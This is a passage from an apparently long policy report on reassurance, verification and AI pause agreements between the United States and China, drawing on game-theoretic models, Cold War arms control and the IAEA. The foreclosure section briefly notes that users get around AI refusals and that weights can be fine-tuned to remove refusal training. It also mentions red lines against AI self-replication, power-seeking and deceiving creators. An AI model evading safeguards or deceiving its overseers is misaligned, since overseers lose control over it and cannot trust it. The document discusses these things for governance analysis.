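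The broader record is more favourable. Goldstein and Freeman's *Three-Way Street* analysed relations among the United States, the Soviet Union and China from 1948 to 1989 and found that the three countries reciprocated and that this improved relations. But Bidgood notes the scholar Nicholas Wheeler's objection that a rival may keep its word on small matters and still break it when the stakes and the temptation are greater. With AI, the temptation might be to dominate the world.

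### Restraint by a country that could dominate

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not threaten their survival even if AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage. This strategy, which they call restraint, is meant to keep a frightened rival from starting a preventive war.

Two difficulties make such a promise harder to believe than an ordinary one. The first, which Patell and Guest call the power-shift problem, is that pressures from allies, trading partners and enemies constrain a country today but might matter little to it once it was far stronger than everyone else. A fine that seems huge now could be trivial to a country whose economy AI had multiplied. The second, the type-shift problem, is that a country's intentions can change. Voters may choose a more aggressive government, or the same leaders may become more ambitious as dominance comes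 within reach.

Patell and Guest borrow a list of four kinds of costly signal from the political scientist Kai Quek:

| Signal | When the state pays | Possible example for AI | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, only if it breaks its promise | A public pledge to respect other countries' sovereignty | The loss of reputation may be small beside the gains from dominance |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Money spent on making AI systems follow published rules | An aggressive state would pay too |
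| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | Permanent staff to maintain those rules | An aggressive state would pay too |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the cost by keeping its promise | Valuable assets deposited with a third country | The deposit may have to be enormous |

Sunk costs fail to reassure a rival here because an aggressive government gains more from avoiding war than a restrained one does. Suppose each side would lose 20 in a war, and dominance would be worth 100 to an aggressive American government but nothing to a restrained one. The restrained government would give up as much as 20 to avoid war. The aggressive one would give up as much as 120, because peace would save it the 20 and let it gain the 100 later. This reverses Kydd's condition, since the untrustworthy government is now willing to give up more for peace. Gorbachev's withdrawals were convincing because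 an aggressive Soviet leader would have lost by making them, whereas an aggressive country that is about to dominate loses nothing by waiting.

### A penalty smaller than the prize

Tying hands can work if the penalty for breaking a promise is large enough. Suppose an American president pledges never to use AI against a rival's sovereignty, and breaking the pledge would do 30 units of damage to the country's reputation. An aggressive government that valued using AI this way at 100 would still gain 70 by breaking its word. It would make the pledge anyway, because doing so might prevent an attack. A peaceful government would make the same pledge, so the rival can't use it to tell which kind of government it faces.

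If the rival would lose 100 by being overpowered, and it thinks there is a 50% chance that the American government is aggressive, it expects to lose 50 by waiting. It would lose only 20 by going to war, so it attacks. A penalty of 60 or even 90 would not change its decision, because an aggressive government would still gain overall by breaking its promise. The rival is safe only when the penalty is at least 100.

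A smaller penalty can be useful when the rival is unsure how much the United States would gain from AI. Suppose the rival is sure that the United States is aggressive but doubts that AI will make it completely dominant. It sees an 85% chance of a limited advantage, from which the United States would gain 25 and the rival would lose 25, and a 15% chance of complete dominance, from which the United States would gain 100 and the rival would lose 100. With no penalty, the rival expects to lose about 36 by waiting (0.85 × 25 + 0.15 × 100), which is more than it would lose in a war, so it attacks. A penalty of 30 would deter the United States from using the limited advantage. The rival's expected loss from waiting would then fall to 15 (0.15 × 100), which is less than it would lose in a war, so it would wait.

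Patell and Guest think real governments would have such doubts. A rival might not know whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States will get one, or whether it would use one to destroy other states. The rival might also expect to catch up, so restraint would have to last only until it did.

In their model, the rival holds back as long as its chance of being overpowered is no greater than the loss from war divided by the loss from being overpowered. With the numbers above, the limit is 20 / 100, or 20%. A restrained government could therefore fail to reassure its rival if the rival saw more than a 20% chance that the government's successor would be aggressive. This limit matters when the penalty is smaller than the prize, because a large enough penalty would deter the successor too.

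### Removing the option to attack

A state could also make itself unable to attack, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. For instance, the United States might build AI systems that cannot design decisive new weapons, or systems that could design them but always refuse to.

Nobody knows how to do this reliably. Users often get AI systems to do things the developers tried to prevent, and anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can cheaply undo its training to refuse. A rival would also have to believe that there was no secret system without the safeguard. A harmless-looking research system might invent a technology with military uses, or help to build a successor without the guarantee.

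A guarantee that carried over from each AI system to its successor would create a further danger, because people would have to make part of each system's behaviour resistant to change. The ability to correct AI systems is one of the main protections against loss of control, so a government that reassured its foreign rivals in this way could leave everyone more exposed to a misaligned system.

### What the United States could do

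Patell and Guest's more practical proposals are weaker. One is to write respect for national sovereignty into model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how an AI system should behave. Officials could make those passages hard to remove by requiring audits and a public process for changes. Another is to build limits into the chips that run AI, but this hardware may take several years to develop.

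The government could also change its own institutions. It could appoint officials with a record of caution about using force, or give more members of Congress access to information about secret weapons programmes that use AI. Congress could demand to be consulted before a first strike, meaning an attack designed to prevent or severely limit retaliation. The wording of this requirement would matter. One earlier bill on war powers covered combat operations that involve members of the armed forces and last more than a week, so it might not have covered an attack by autonomous weapons that involved no soldiers and was over in a day.

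Some of these measures could backfire. If the Pentagon announced new rules for AI-designed weapons, a rival might conclude that such weapons were nearly ready.

The more drastic proposals would require the United States to give up some control. It could keep a large share of its AI chips in a country where it has little power and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. To prevent that, the United States would have to attack both countries at once, which is harder than attacking one. Patell and Guest also consider weapons that switch themselves off when they enter a rival's airspace, and systems that would automatically disable American data centres after a first strike. The more severe the automatic punishment, the more damage a false alarm would do. Patell and Guest think Washington is very unlikely to accept such arrangements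 today, and they are not convinced that it should.

They argue that reassurance is difficult if the rival is certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and wants to use it. Reassurance might then need both major policy changes and technical breakthroughs. If the rival has realistic doubts, a combination of modest measures could keep it from attacking. They treat restraint as one option to compare with others, such as preserving a balance of AI power.

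### Does restraint concede too much?

Patell and Guest argue that restraint serves American interests, because even a war that the United States won would be extremely damaging. This is their reply to the possible objection that the United States would be making concessions to its adversaries and getting nothing in return. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for winning a nuclear war.

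The less likely preventive war is, the weaker this reply becomes, and the researchers Patell and Guest cite disagree widely about how likely such a war is. If it is unlikely, the United States would make sacrifices for protection it hardly needs. There is also a risk of extortion, because once a country has a reliable way of binding itself, rivals may demand that it do so on other matters. Patell and Guest think respect for sovereignty is a reasonable demand but leave open how to keep the demands from growing.

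A larger limitation of restraint, for existential risk, is that it concerns how a government would use powerful AI, not whether the AI would obey. Restraint could reduce the danger from a misaligned system only indirectly, by giving a frightened rival less reason to rush.

### The Pugwash conferences

Officials can give each other private assurances they don't mean, but Patell and Guest think regular diplomacy can still reveal what a government wants and whether its intentions are changing. They count unofficial dialogue as part of this diplomacy. In it, scientists and former officials can discuss ideas that their governments are not ready to propose.

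The best-known precedent is the Pugwash conferences. In July 1957, 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia, to discuss the danger of nuclear weapons. The meetings continued, and in 1995 Pugwash and one of its founders, the physicist Joseph Rotblat, shared the Nobel Peace Prize.

The clearest trace of Pugwash in official diplomacy is a proposal for sealed, automatic earthquake sensors. In September 1962, American and Soviet participants suggested that such sensors could detect underground nuclear tests with fewer foreign inspectors on Soviet soil. That December, Khrushchev offered Kennedy three of these sensor stations. But the governments could not agree on how many inspections they still needed, and the 1963 treaty did not cover underground tests.

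Pugwash may have had more influence on the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. From 1964, American participants told their Soviet colleagues that defences would lead the other side to build more missiles. Soviet leaders at first found this absurd. Kosygin was still arguing for missile defences when he met President Johnson in 1967, but Moscow signed the treaty five years later. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista argued in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) that contacts between scientists helped to change Soviet policy. But missile defences were expensive and worked badly, and American plans to build them gave Moscow another reason to want a limit.

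There is fairly good evidence that Pugwash carried ideas between governments, but only weak evidence that it caused treaties. Many participants were also government advisers, so it is hard to separate what they achieved at the meetings from what they achieved as advisers. Moscow chose the Soviet delegates, who could not speak freely but could take an argument back to people with power.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

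The closest equivalent for AI is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which bring together senior Chinese and Western scientists. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists meetings in Oxford in 2023, Beijing and Venice in 2024, and Shanghai in July 2025, where participants included Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao. As of March 2026, it listed no meeting for that year.

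The main product has been a series of joint statements. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) report in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that the Beijing meeting called for "decisive action" to avoid global catastrophe. The meeting also proposed red lines, which, according to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, would prohibit developing systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power or deceive their creators.

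In Venice the scientists discussed how governments could enforce such limits. Under IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), developers would have to show their domestic authorities that a system will not cross the red lines, and an international body would coordinate standards. The statement also calls on states to prepare for emergencies and support research on independent verification.

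No government has clearly acted on these proposals. Several governments now require developers to publish safety plans or warn about loss of control, but they had many other sources for those ideas. No letter like Khrushchev's, in which a leader takes up a specific proposal from the scientists, has become public. Scientists had been meeting at Pugwash for five years before that letter, so the lack of one for IDAIS does not prove that the dialogues have failed, though AI may leave them less time.

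### How far China shares the concern

Unofficial talks have a better chance of influencing policy if both governments already fear the same thing. Greminger (2026), in *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*, argues that a shared sense of threat may be enough to get even these rivals to talk. He notes that in July 2026 Xi called for measures to prevent AI risks. Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, reports that Xi called for joint action against the misuse of AI during a visit to Washington in September and said that AI "must be kept under human control".

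When China's leader talks this way, the concern is harder to portray as purely Western, and Chinese scientists can probably raise it more easily at home. But these promises are not costly signals in Kydd's sense, because they might come from a government that feared losing control of AI or from one that mainly wanted more influence over global rules.

Other Chinese reactions in September were much cooler. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) describes a widespread belief that the state could handle a rogue system by pulling the plug, shutting down the internet and arresting those responsible. Lee recounts that when Amodei called for pacing with China's cooperation, the foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering". The two governments agreed to an official dialogue later that month, but neither agreed to slow down.

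China may object more to who sets the terms than to the idea of a shared danger. Beijing released its own updated risk framework in the same week that it rejected the American plan, according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026). Lim (2026), in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, argues that Beijing wants an equal role in setting international AI standards. If so, it may accept a limit that Chinese scientists helped to design but reject a similar one from an American company.

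Washington would have stronger evidence of Chinese concern if Beijing delayed a powerful model because of a safety problem, or let foreign experts test one before its release. Either step could weaken China's position in the AI race, and a government that saw no danger would be reluctant to accept that.

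## Agreements to limit or pause AI, and how compliance would be checked

Hotlines and joint statements leave each country free to build whatever AI it likes. Several groups want governments to go further and limit how powerful new AI systems can be, or halt their development for some years. Neither the United States nor China would accept such a deal on trust, so each would need a way to check that the other was complying.

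### What a limit would cover

Most proposals start with computing power, usually called compute, because inspectors cannot measure ideas. Training a leading AI model takes many thousands of specialised chips in large buildings that use a great deal of electricity. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), the compute needed for such training roughly doubled every six months over the previous decade.

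An agreement could limit chips, data centres, training runs or research, and each leaves different gaps:

| What the agreement limits | How a rival could check | What might escape |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Inspect chip factories, follow sales records, count chips on site | Smuggled chips, or old ones with poor records |
| Data centres | Compare declarations with satellite pictures and visits | Small or underground sites |
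| Training runs | Audit records, install monitoring devices, repeat a sample of the work | Training that looks like ordinary customer use |
| Research | Interview staff, review code, require publication | A better method that a few people keep to themselves |

If a country declared a million advanced chips in 40 data centres, foreign inspectors could visit, count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. These inspections could start immediately if governments let the inspectors in, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), which also describes chips that could prove their location remotely. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes chips that would automatically report a forbidden use.

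The inspectors then compare their count with the factories' sales records and find that 15,000 chips are missing. The chips may have broken, or they may be running in a secret data centre. The other government has to judge which is more likely, decide whether 15,000 chips are enough to matter, and choose a response, such as demanding another visit or resuming its own training. Gan points to an American assessment of START, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, which similarly treated collecting information, judging the importance of a violation and having countermeasures ready in time as separate problems. Good cameras solve only the first of these.

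### Why arms control is rare

An arms race is as puzzling as war, since a deal could save both sides the cost. States rarely make such deals, usually explained by each side's fear that the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, consider this explanation incomplete, because a state could always prove its compliance by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time.

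Inspections also reveal information that isn't needed to check compliance. A visit to confirm that a base holds no banned missiles may also show how to attack the base. An agreement therefore has to allow enough inspection to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather use what it has learned than keep the agreement.

Suppose a state gains 30 by cheating if nobody notices and loses 20 if somebody does. It no longer expects to gain from cheating once the chance of detection reaches 60%. Suppose also that each ten percentage points of detection requires access that gives the inspecting side a military advantage of 2, and that the inspecting side will break the agreement if its advantage exceeds 15. The agreement can then hold if the chance of detection is between 60% and 75%. If the same access gave an advantage of 3 instead of 2, the inspecting side would break the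 agreement once the chance of detection passed 50%, so no level of inspection would keep both sides to it.

If complete openness is harmless, Coe and Vaynman's model always allows some agreement, however great the temptation to cheat. Under perfect monitoring, a state would immediately notice its rival arming and could respond as well as it could without a deal. Until then, both sides would save the cost of arming. In the model, an agreement is therefore possible even when the prize for cheating is a decisive strategic advantage, as it might be with AI.

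Weapons inspections carried risks for Iraq. By 1996 Saddam Hussein had suspended his programmes for weapons of mass destruction, yet his government kept obstructing inspectors, especially at his palaces and the offices of the Special Security Office. That office had hidden the weapons programmes, but it also protected Saddam, and the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. The CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams. American officials mostly took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman conclude that fully open inspections would have prevented the 2003 invasion. This assumes that weapons were Washington's main reason for invading.

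Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build in open dockyards, so spies could count them without anyone's permission. Aircraft were harder to monitor, because a factory that made passenger planes could soon make bombers. Inspectors could have told the difference, but Britain refused to admit them because they would have seen how low its stocks of war material were. The First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard", and France might have stopped relying on British protection if it had found out.

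The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a freeze in 1964 but reached a similar agreement in the SALT I talks a few years later, after satellites had made missile silos easy to count. Mobile missiles were still hard to count. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections at any time and in any place, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its most sensitive factories. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles allowed much narrower inspections.

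### What inspectors would see in an AI data centre

A large data centre is easy to find, but the same chips can answer customers' questions one day and train a more powerful model the next. This makes it more like an interwar aircraft factory, which could build civilian or military planes, than a battleship, which had only a military use. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) describe the general dilemma that states want to restrain a technology's military uses without giving up its civilian ones.

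Inspections could also expose the secrets a rival most wants. An inspector with full access to a data center might copy the weights of an unreleased model, learn how the company trains it, or read customers' private data. If intelligence agencies rent space on the same machines, their work would be exposed too. Even a list of sites and their power connections would help a country plan sabotage. China would probably worry about inspections more than the United States would, since less is public about its industry and government. Coe and Vaynman expect closed states to find inspections more dangerous for this reason.

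An AI agreement could follow the compromise in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which gave inspectors wide access to reactors and centrifuge plants but did not provide for monitoring at military bases. A similar AI agreement would open commercial data centres to inspectors and leave military ones closed. This would be safe only if the closed ones were too small to train a dangerous model.

A neutral inspection agency could help if both sides trusted it to report violations and nothing else. Better instruments might also help. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a device used under the 1987 missile treaty. Two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, looked the same from outside, and the treaty banned only the SS-20. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads, with little disruption to the site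 and without having to see inside the missile.

Engineers are looking for ways to check how AI chips are used. Chips training a model together have to exchange far more data than chips answering questions, so an agreement could restrict the connections between groups of chips, leaving enough capacity to serve customers but not for a large training run. Another approach is to record what goes in and out of each machine and repeat a random sample of the work on a separate computer. If inspectors repeated one job in every thousand, an operator who slipped in 3,000 forbidden jobs would have only about a 5% chance of escaping detection, and a large training run would involve far more work than that.

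The separate computer raises the same problem of trust, because it might leak the operator's secrets if the inspectors supply it, or produce false results if the operator does. Checking only totals, such as how much compute went into training overall, would probably not be enough, according to *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*.

How soon such equipment could be ready is uncertain. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds that, even on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, governments could verify rules for AI in data centres within a few years with a serious effort, partly by installing special hardware. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay on a proposed agreement between the United States and China, estimates one to two years. So inspectors in mid-2026 could have counted chips but had no proven equipment yet to show what the chips were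 doing. The think tank IFP recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, which would let the two countries learn which measures each would accept before they needed them.

Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, argue that AI researchers have to help lead this work. Nuclear inspectors take physical measurements that any trained expert can repeat. No comparable test can detect harmful behaviour in an AI system before it happens, and methods for examining a model's inner workings do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. Diplomats cannot negotiate a limit on a property that nobody can measure, and researchers are the people who might learn to measure it. Fujimoto and Benz write about military AI, where they think it may be too early for arms control and confidence-building measures may have to come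 first. Their argument is weaker for a limit on chips, which inspectors can count without understanding the model.

### Treaties with a compute threshold

Most draft treaties set a threshold for the compute used to train a model, measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) compare proposals made since 2023 and find thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. The highest is 10,000 times the lowest, equal to more than six years of growth at the United Nations' rate. The European Union's AI Act also uses 10²⁵, but only to decide which models face extra rules. Some drafts add a higher threshold above which only a joint international laboratory could build models, and a few add another above which nobody could.

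As algorithms improve, developers need less compute to build an equally capable model, so a compute threshold has to fall over time to have the same effect. One draft agreement has governments review the threshold once a year. Other researchers think governments may need to review it every couple of months.

Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty. A developer could go above the threshold, but auditors would examine the model, the company's security and its management. An international network of AI safety institutes could order a pause if the risk was unacceptable. Governments that disagree about how dangerous AI is could all sign, since a pause would depend only on what the auditors found.

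But this relies heavily on tests that are still unreliable. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that a small change in a test's wording can alter the result, and that Britain's AI institute says tests cannot certify a system as safe. A model with unclear results would therefore go ahead if regulators had to prove danger, but would be stopped if developers had to prove safety. With tests this weak, requiring developers to prove safety might make the treaty work almost like a ban.

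In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) propose a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would cap training runs, track chips, and prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. They believe the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but that new methods could weaken it and that the political will does not exist. The research ban is probably the hardest part to accept, because governments would have to monitor scientists' work as well as how chips are used.

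In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) suggest an intermediate step. Governments would first build an "Off Switch", the legal and technical means to halt AI development, and decide later whether to use it. A government could support this without believing that a halt is necessary now, but it would still have to let inspectors in.

### Plan A

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published Plan A, a more detailed proposal written as a year-by-year story of what the group thinks the United States should do. The group calls for a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China, which would spread changes that might otherwise take a single year over perhaps a decade (Axios, *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence*, 2026).

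In the story, the two countries reach an agreement in 2029. Each declares its compute. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the world temporarily stops training new models while negotiators work out the details. Existing models can keep serving customers. Chip factories, large buyers and data centres must register with their government and admit inspectors. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* adds that buyers would need permission to resell chips. Both countries then move nearly all their chips to licensed data centres that the other side can audit.

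Training resumes under a ceiling on capability, which both countries raise at the same time. In 2035 they pause when their AI systems are about as capable as the best human experts. They keep these systems in heavily guarded data centres and use them to work on alignment, then restart in 2040.

*Introducing Plan A* gives several reasons for not pausing forever. Arms control agreements tend to collapse. Russia and the United States let New START expire in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Chips and algorithms keep improving, so a dangerous model might eventually run on equipment small enough to hide anywhere. The AI Futures Project also expects inspectors to trace only 98.5% of existing chips. It estimates that a secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage, but an unexpected improvement in algorithms could make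 that time much shorter.

The plan assumes wise American leaders but tries to show China acting in its own interest. China would gain because it is behind, and an enforced tie is better than losing. The deal would be harder to sell in Washington because the United States would be giving up its lead. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the story has a president rapidly take charge of AI companies, reorganise the country's data centres and commit the country to a decade-long foreign agreement. Friedman also thinks the plan overlooks how far AI could increase the Communist Party's power within China.

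New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* summarises a 2026 book in which Vaynman argues that the uncertainty that follows a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible. Such uncertainty could help start an agreement like Plan A, but the agreement would then have to survive later changes of government in both countries.

### How long a pause could last

Gan uses a formal model to ask how long two countries would keep to a pause that each could secretly break. In the model, one country is six months ahead of the other.

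The follower makes progress through its own research and by picking up ideas from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion is fast when there is a lot to copy and slows as the gap closes. If *G* is the gap, *a* is the follower's own progress per month, and *δ* is the share of the remaining gap it closes each month by copying, the follower catches up with a leader that has stopped after:

*catch-up time = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ*

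This version assumes that the follower's own research proceeds at a constant speed. Suppose the gap is 100 points, the follower's own research gains it 3.4 points a month, and copying closes the remaining gap at a rate of 13% a month. The follower initially gains about 16 points a month, but it slows down as there is less left to copy. It therefore needs about 12 months to catch up, rather than the six it would need at its initial pace. After six months it is still 32 points behind.

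If both countries pause, the gap in capability stays the same, but both keep adding chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that four times the compute makes research twice as fast. If the follower breaks the agreement after two years, its research starts four times as fast as it would have on the first day. In the full model, its catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.61 months after a year and 5.74 after two. The longer the pause lasts, the less time the leader has to notice and respond. In Fudenberg and Koh's race model, by contrast, the delay before a rival discovers cheating stays the same.

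Gan then assigns payoffs. Survival is worth 1 to each country and control over the future is worth 4, which the two share equally unless one of them cheats successfully. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one secretly advances and 40% if both race. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. This gives:

*both pause: 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5*

*cheat successfully: 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2*

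*both race: 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0*

If the other country discovers the cheating in time, it restarts its own programme and both end up with 1.0. A cheater with a 32% chance of timely discovery can expect about 2.5, the same as from complying, so 32% is enough to deter it. As the pause goes on, however, inspectors have less time to make that discovery, so they have to look harder and the monitoring costs more:

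| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time, in months | Cost of enough monitoring | What each country has left |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1.0, so neither country will pay more than 1.5 for monitoring. The cost passes that level after 18.9 months, when the catch-up time drops below 6.89 months. Changing one assumption at a time moves the date considerably:

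| Assumption | Last month in which cooperation holds |
|---|---:|
| Basic example | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| Both countries do the same safety research and verify it | 25.5 |
| A country needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind | Never holds |

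Shared safety research helps because it cuts the chance of catastrophe under cooperation, from 10% to 6.8% in the example, so both countries have more to lose by cheating. The 31.8 months for cheaper monitoring are close to the maximum for a pause planned to last 36 months, because after that the scheduled restart would come before a cheater could catch up.

These figures in months are not forecasts, because they depend on payoffs, a monitoring cost and chances of catastrophe that Gan chose as illustrations, and on a six-month lead and 12-month catch-up time taken from the AI Futures Project. The model also treats being overtaken during a pause as a strategic defeat for the leader, even though the leader in the same example would still reach the final level of capability first after restarting. The dates are less dependable than the direction of the effect, which is that a secret advance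 takes less time as compute grows, if nothing else changes.

Even while cooperation holds, this level of monitoring provides weak protection. A 32% chance of discovery removes the incentive to cheat, but a government that cheated anyway would go undetected 68% of the time. Reducing that chance to 10% would take about six times as much monitoring and cost 5.2 at the start of the pause, more than three times what either country would pay.

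The threat to restart also has to be believable. In Gan's separate simulation of AI development, a race begun at the start of the pause carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. At that risk, the leader would rather let the follower win than race, so the threat doesn't deter the follower. The threat becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research, and cooperation then lasts until month 10.4. Extreme danger gives both countries a strong reason to want a pause but makes the pause harder to enforce.

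Plan A's final pause would last 60 months, much longer than any result in the table. Its audited data centres would slow a cheater by forcing it to rely on hidden chips. If those gave the follower 1.5% of its usual compute, its own research would run at about 12% of its normal speed. In the simplified version above, its catch-up time would then rise from 12 months to about 27, if it could still copy as quickly.

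But Plan A would also make AI research public, and raising the ceiling together would bring the two countries closer to equality. Open research makes a dangerous project harder to hide, but it gives a follower more to copy. Gan finds that cooperation between two equally capable countries lasts 12.4 months if a 12-month lead is decisive, and never begins if a six-month lead is enough. A freeze on new chips would address the problem more directly, since the catch-up time shrinks only because compute grows, but it would deprive hospitals, companies and other civilian users of those chips.

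Gan's monitoring cost includes only resources, not the risk that inspections expose secrets, which is the main obstacle in Coe and Vaynman's account. Suppose each country also loses 0.5 in security by opening its data centres to inspection. Each would then accept a monitoring cost of at most 1.0, and cooperation in the basic example would end just before month 6 instead of at month 18.9. If the security loss were greater than about 0.64, neither country would agree to the pause.

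## Permanent international institutions for AI

Two governments that agree to limit AI need people to collect their declarations, hear their complaints and lower the compute threshold as algorithms improve. They could negotiate these matters each time they come up, or set up a permanent institution with its own staff and rules, as states have done for nuclear energy, trade and disease.

### What an institution adds to an agreement

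A permanent office can put together information that no single government has. If eight countries each report one odd intrusion by an AI agent, none of them has much reason for alarm, but an office that receives all eight reports might notice that the same system caused them.

Governments also have more to lose by breaking a rule when they expect to keep dealing with each other. Suppose a government can gain 3 by breaking a rule but will then lose all later cooperation, which is worth 1 a year (these numbers are invented). If the relationship has a 90% chance each year of lasting another year, later cooperation is worth 9 on average, so the government keeps the rule. At 70%, it is worth only 2.3, and the government breaks the rule. An institution that outlasts changes of leader can raise that chance. The institution helps much less if one government expects AI to make it so strong that it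 will never need the other's cooperation again.

Institutions also give governments a routine way to handle disputes. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union set up the Standing Consultative Commission, where they could privately raise doubts about compliance with their missile treaties. Soviet officials complained there that American construction shelters hid missile silos from Soviet satellites, and the United States later made the shelters smaller.

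A permanent institution can change its rules without negotiating a new treaty. Members of the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, can tighten the limits on gases it already covers by a two-thirds vote that includes most rich and most developing members. The new limits bind every member about six months later, even those that voted against them. An AI treaty could adjust a compute threshold this way, if the United States and China were willing to be bound by votes they might lose.

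Most treaties change more slowly. Members of the World Health Organization's tobacco convention adopted a protocol on smuggling in 2012, but it took effect only in 2018. *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health* nonetheless argues that treaty obligations give national rules more weight in court, as Uruguay found when it defended its tobacco controls. An AI treaty might similarly help a country sued by an AI company. The article also warns that treaty talks are expensive and may fail or produce an unworkable treaty, and that any benefits come late.

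### A scientific panel

The least intrusive design is a scientific panel like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which has assessed climate research since 1988. The climate panel gives governments that disagree about policy a common account of the evidence, but it does no research of its own and cannot tell anyone to cut emissions.

Governments approve the main summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) line by line, which makes it hard for them to reject the findings later but lets them tone the findings down. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* warns that such panels lose authority when they fail to balance political legitimacy with scientific credibility. Such panels can also be slow. The IPCC takes five to seven years over each full assessment, and an AI panel working at that pace would describe systems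 no longer in use.

### An inspection body like the atomic agency

Proposals for an AI inspectorate usually copy the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). President Eisenhower proposed the agency in December 1953, and it began work in 1957. At first it could inspect only what countries chose to submit. Its reach grew after the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, because members without nuclear weapons had to declare all their nuclear material and let the agency check it.

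Inspectors measure this material, seal containers and install cameras. They aim to notice within about a month if 8 kilograms of separated plutonium, roughly enough for one bomb, have gone missing. The agency has been fairly good at accounting for what countries declare and much worse at finding what they hide. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had a large secret programme to enrich uranium, some of it at a site they had visited regularly.

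The agency did better in North Korea in 1992, when its samples showed that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. But detection did not stop North Korea, which refused a further inspection, later left the treaty, and tested a bomb in 2006.

In 1997, more than 43 years after Eisenhower's speech, the agency's board approved the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit more places at short notice and look for traces of undeclared work. Countries can still decline to join it. Inspectors still depended on tips after 1997. An Iranian opposition group exposed the enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, and Western leaders exposed a second one, at Fordow, in 2009.

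An AI agency with the IAEA's original powers would probably repeat the IAEA's mistake in Iraq, counting the chips in declared data centres and missing those elsewhere. It would also have less time to act, because a thief can copy a model's weights in hours, whereas an enrichment plant takes years to build.

A larger difference is that an AI agency would be of little use unless it could inspect the United States and China. The IAEA mostly checks weaker countries, because the five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers open only civilian sites of their own choosing to inspection.

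In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a lighter version resembling the International Civil Aviation Organization, which audits national aviation regulators instead of individual airlines. An AI organisation would certify each country's regulator, and members would refuse to import AI products from countries without a certificate. The threat of losing trade would give countries some incentive to follow the rules, but it would have little effect on a military project that doesn't sell products.

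### A joint laboratory

Governments could merge rival AI projects instead of monitoring them. The usual model is CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that twelve European states founded in 1954. Scholefield and colleagues describe a draft treaty under which only a Joint AI Safety Laboratory could train models using between 10²³ and 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and nobody could train models using more. The laboratory would also study alignment. At the growth rate the United Nations reports, the compute used for leading models would grow from the bottom of that range to the top in about four years. Another proposal would reserve all training above 10²⁴ FLOP for a Multinational AGI Consortium.

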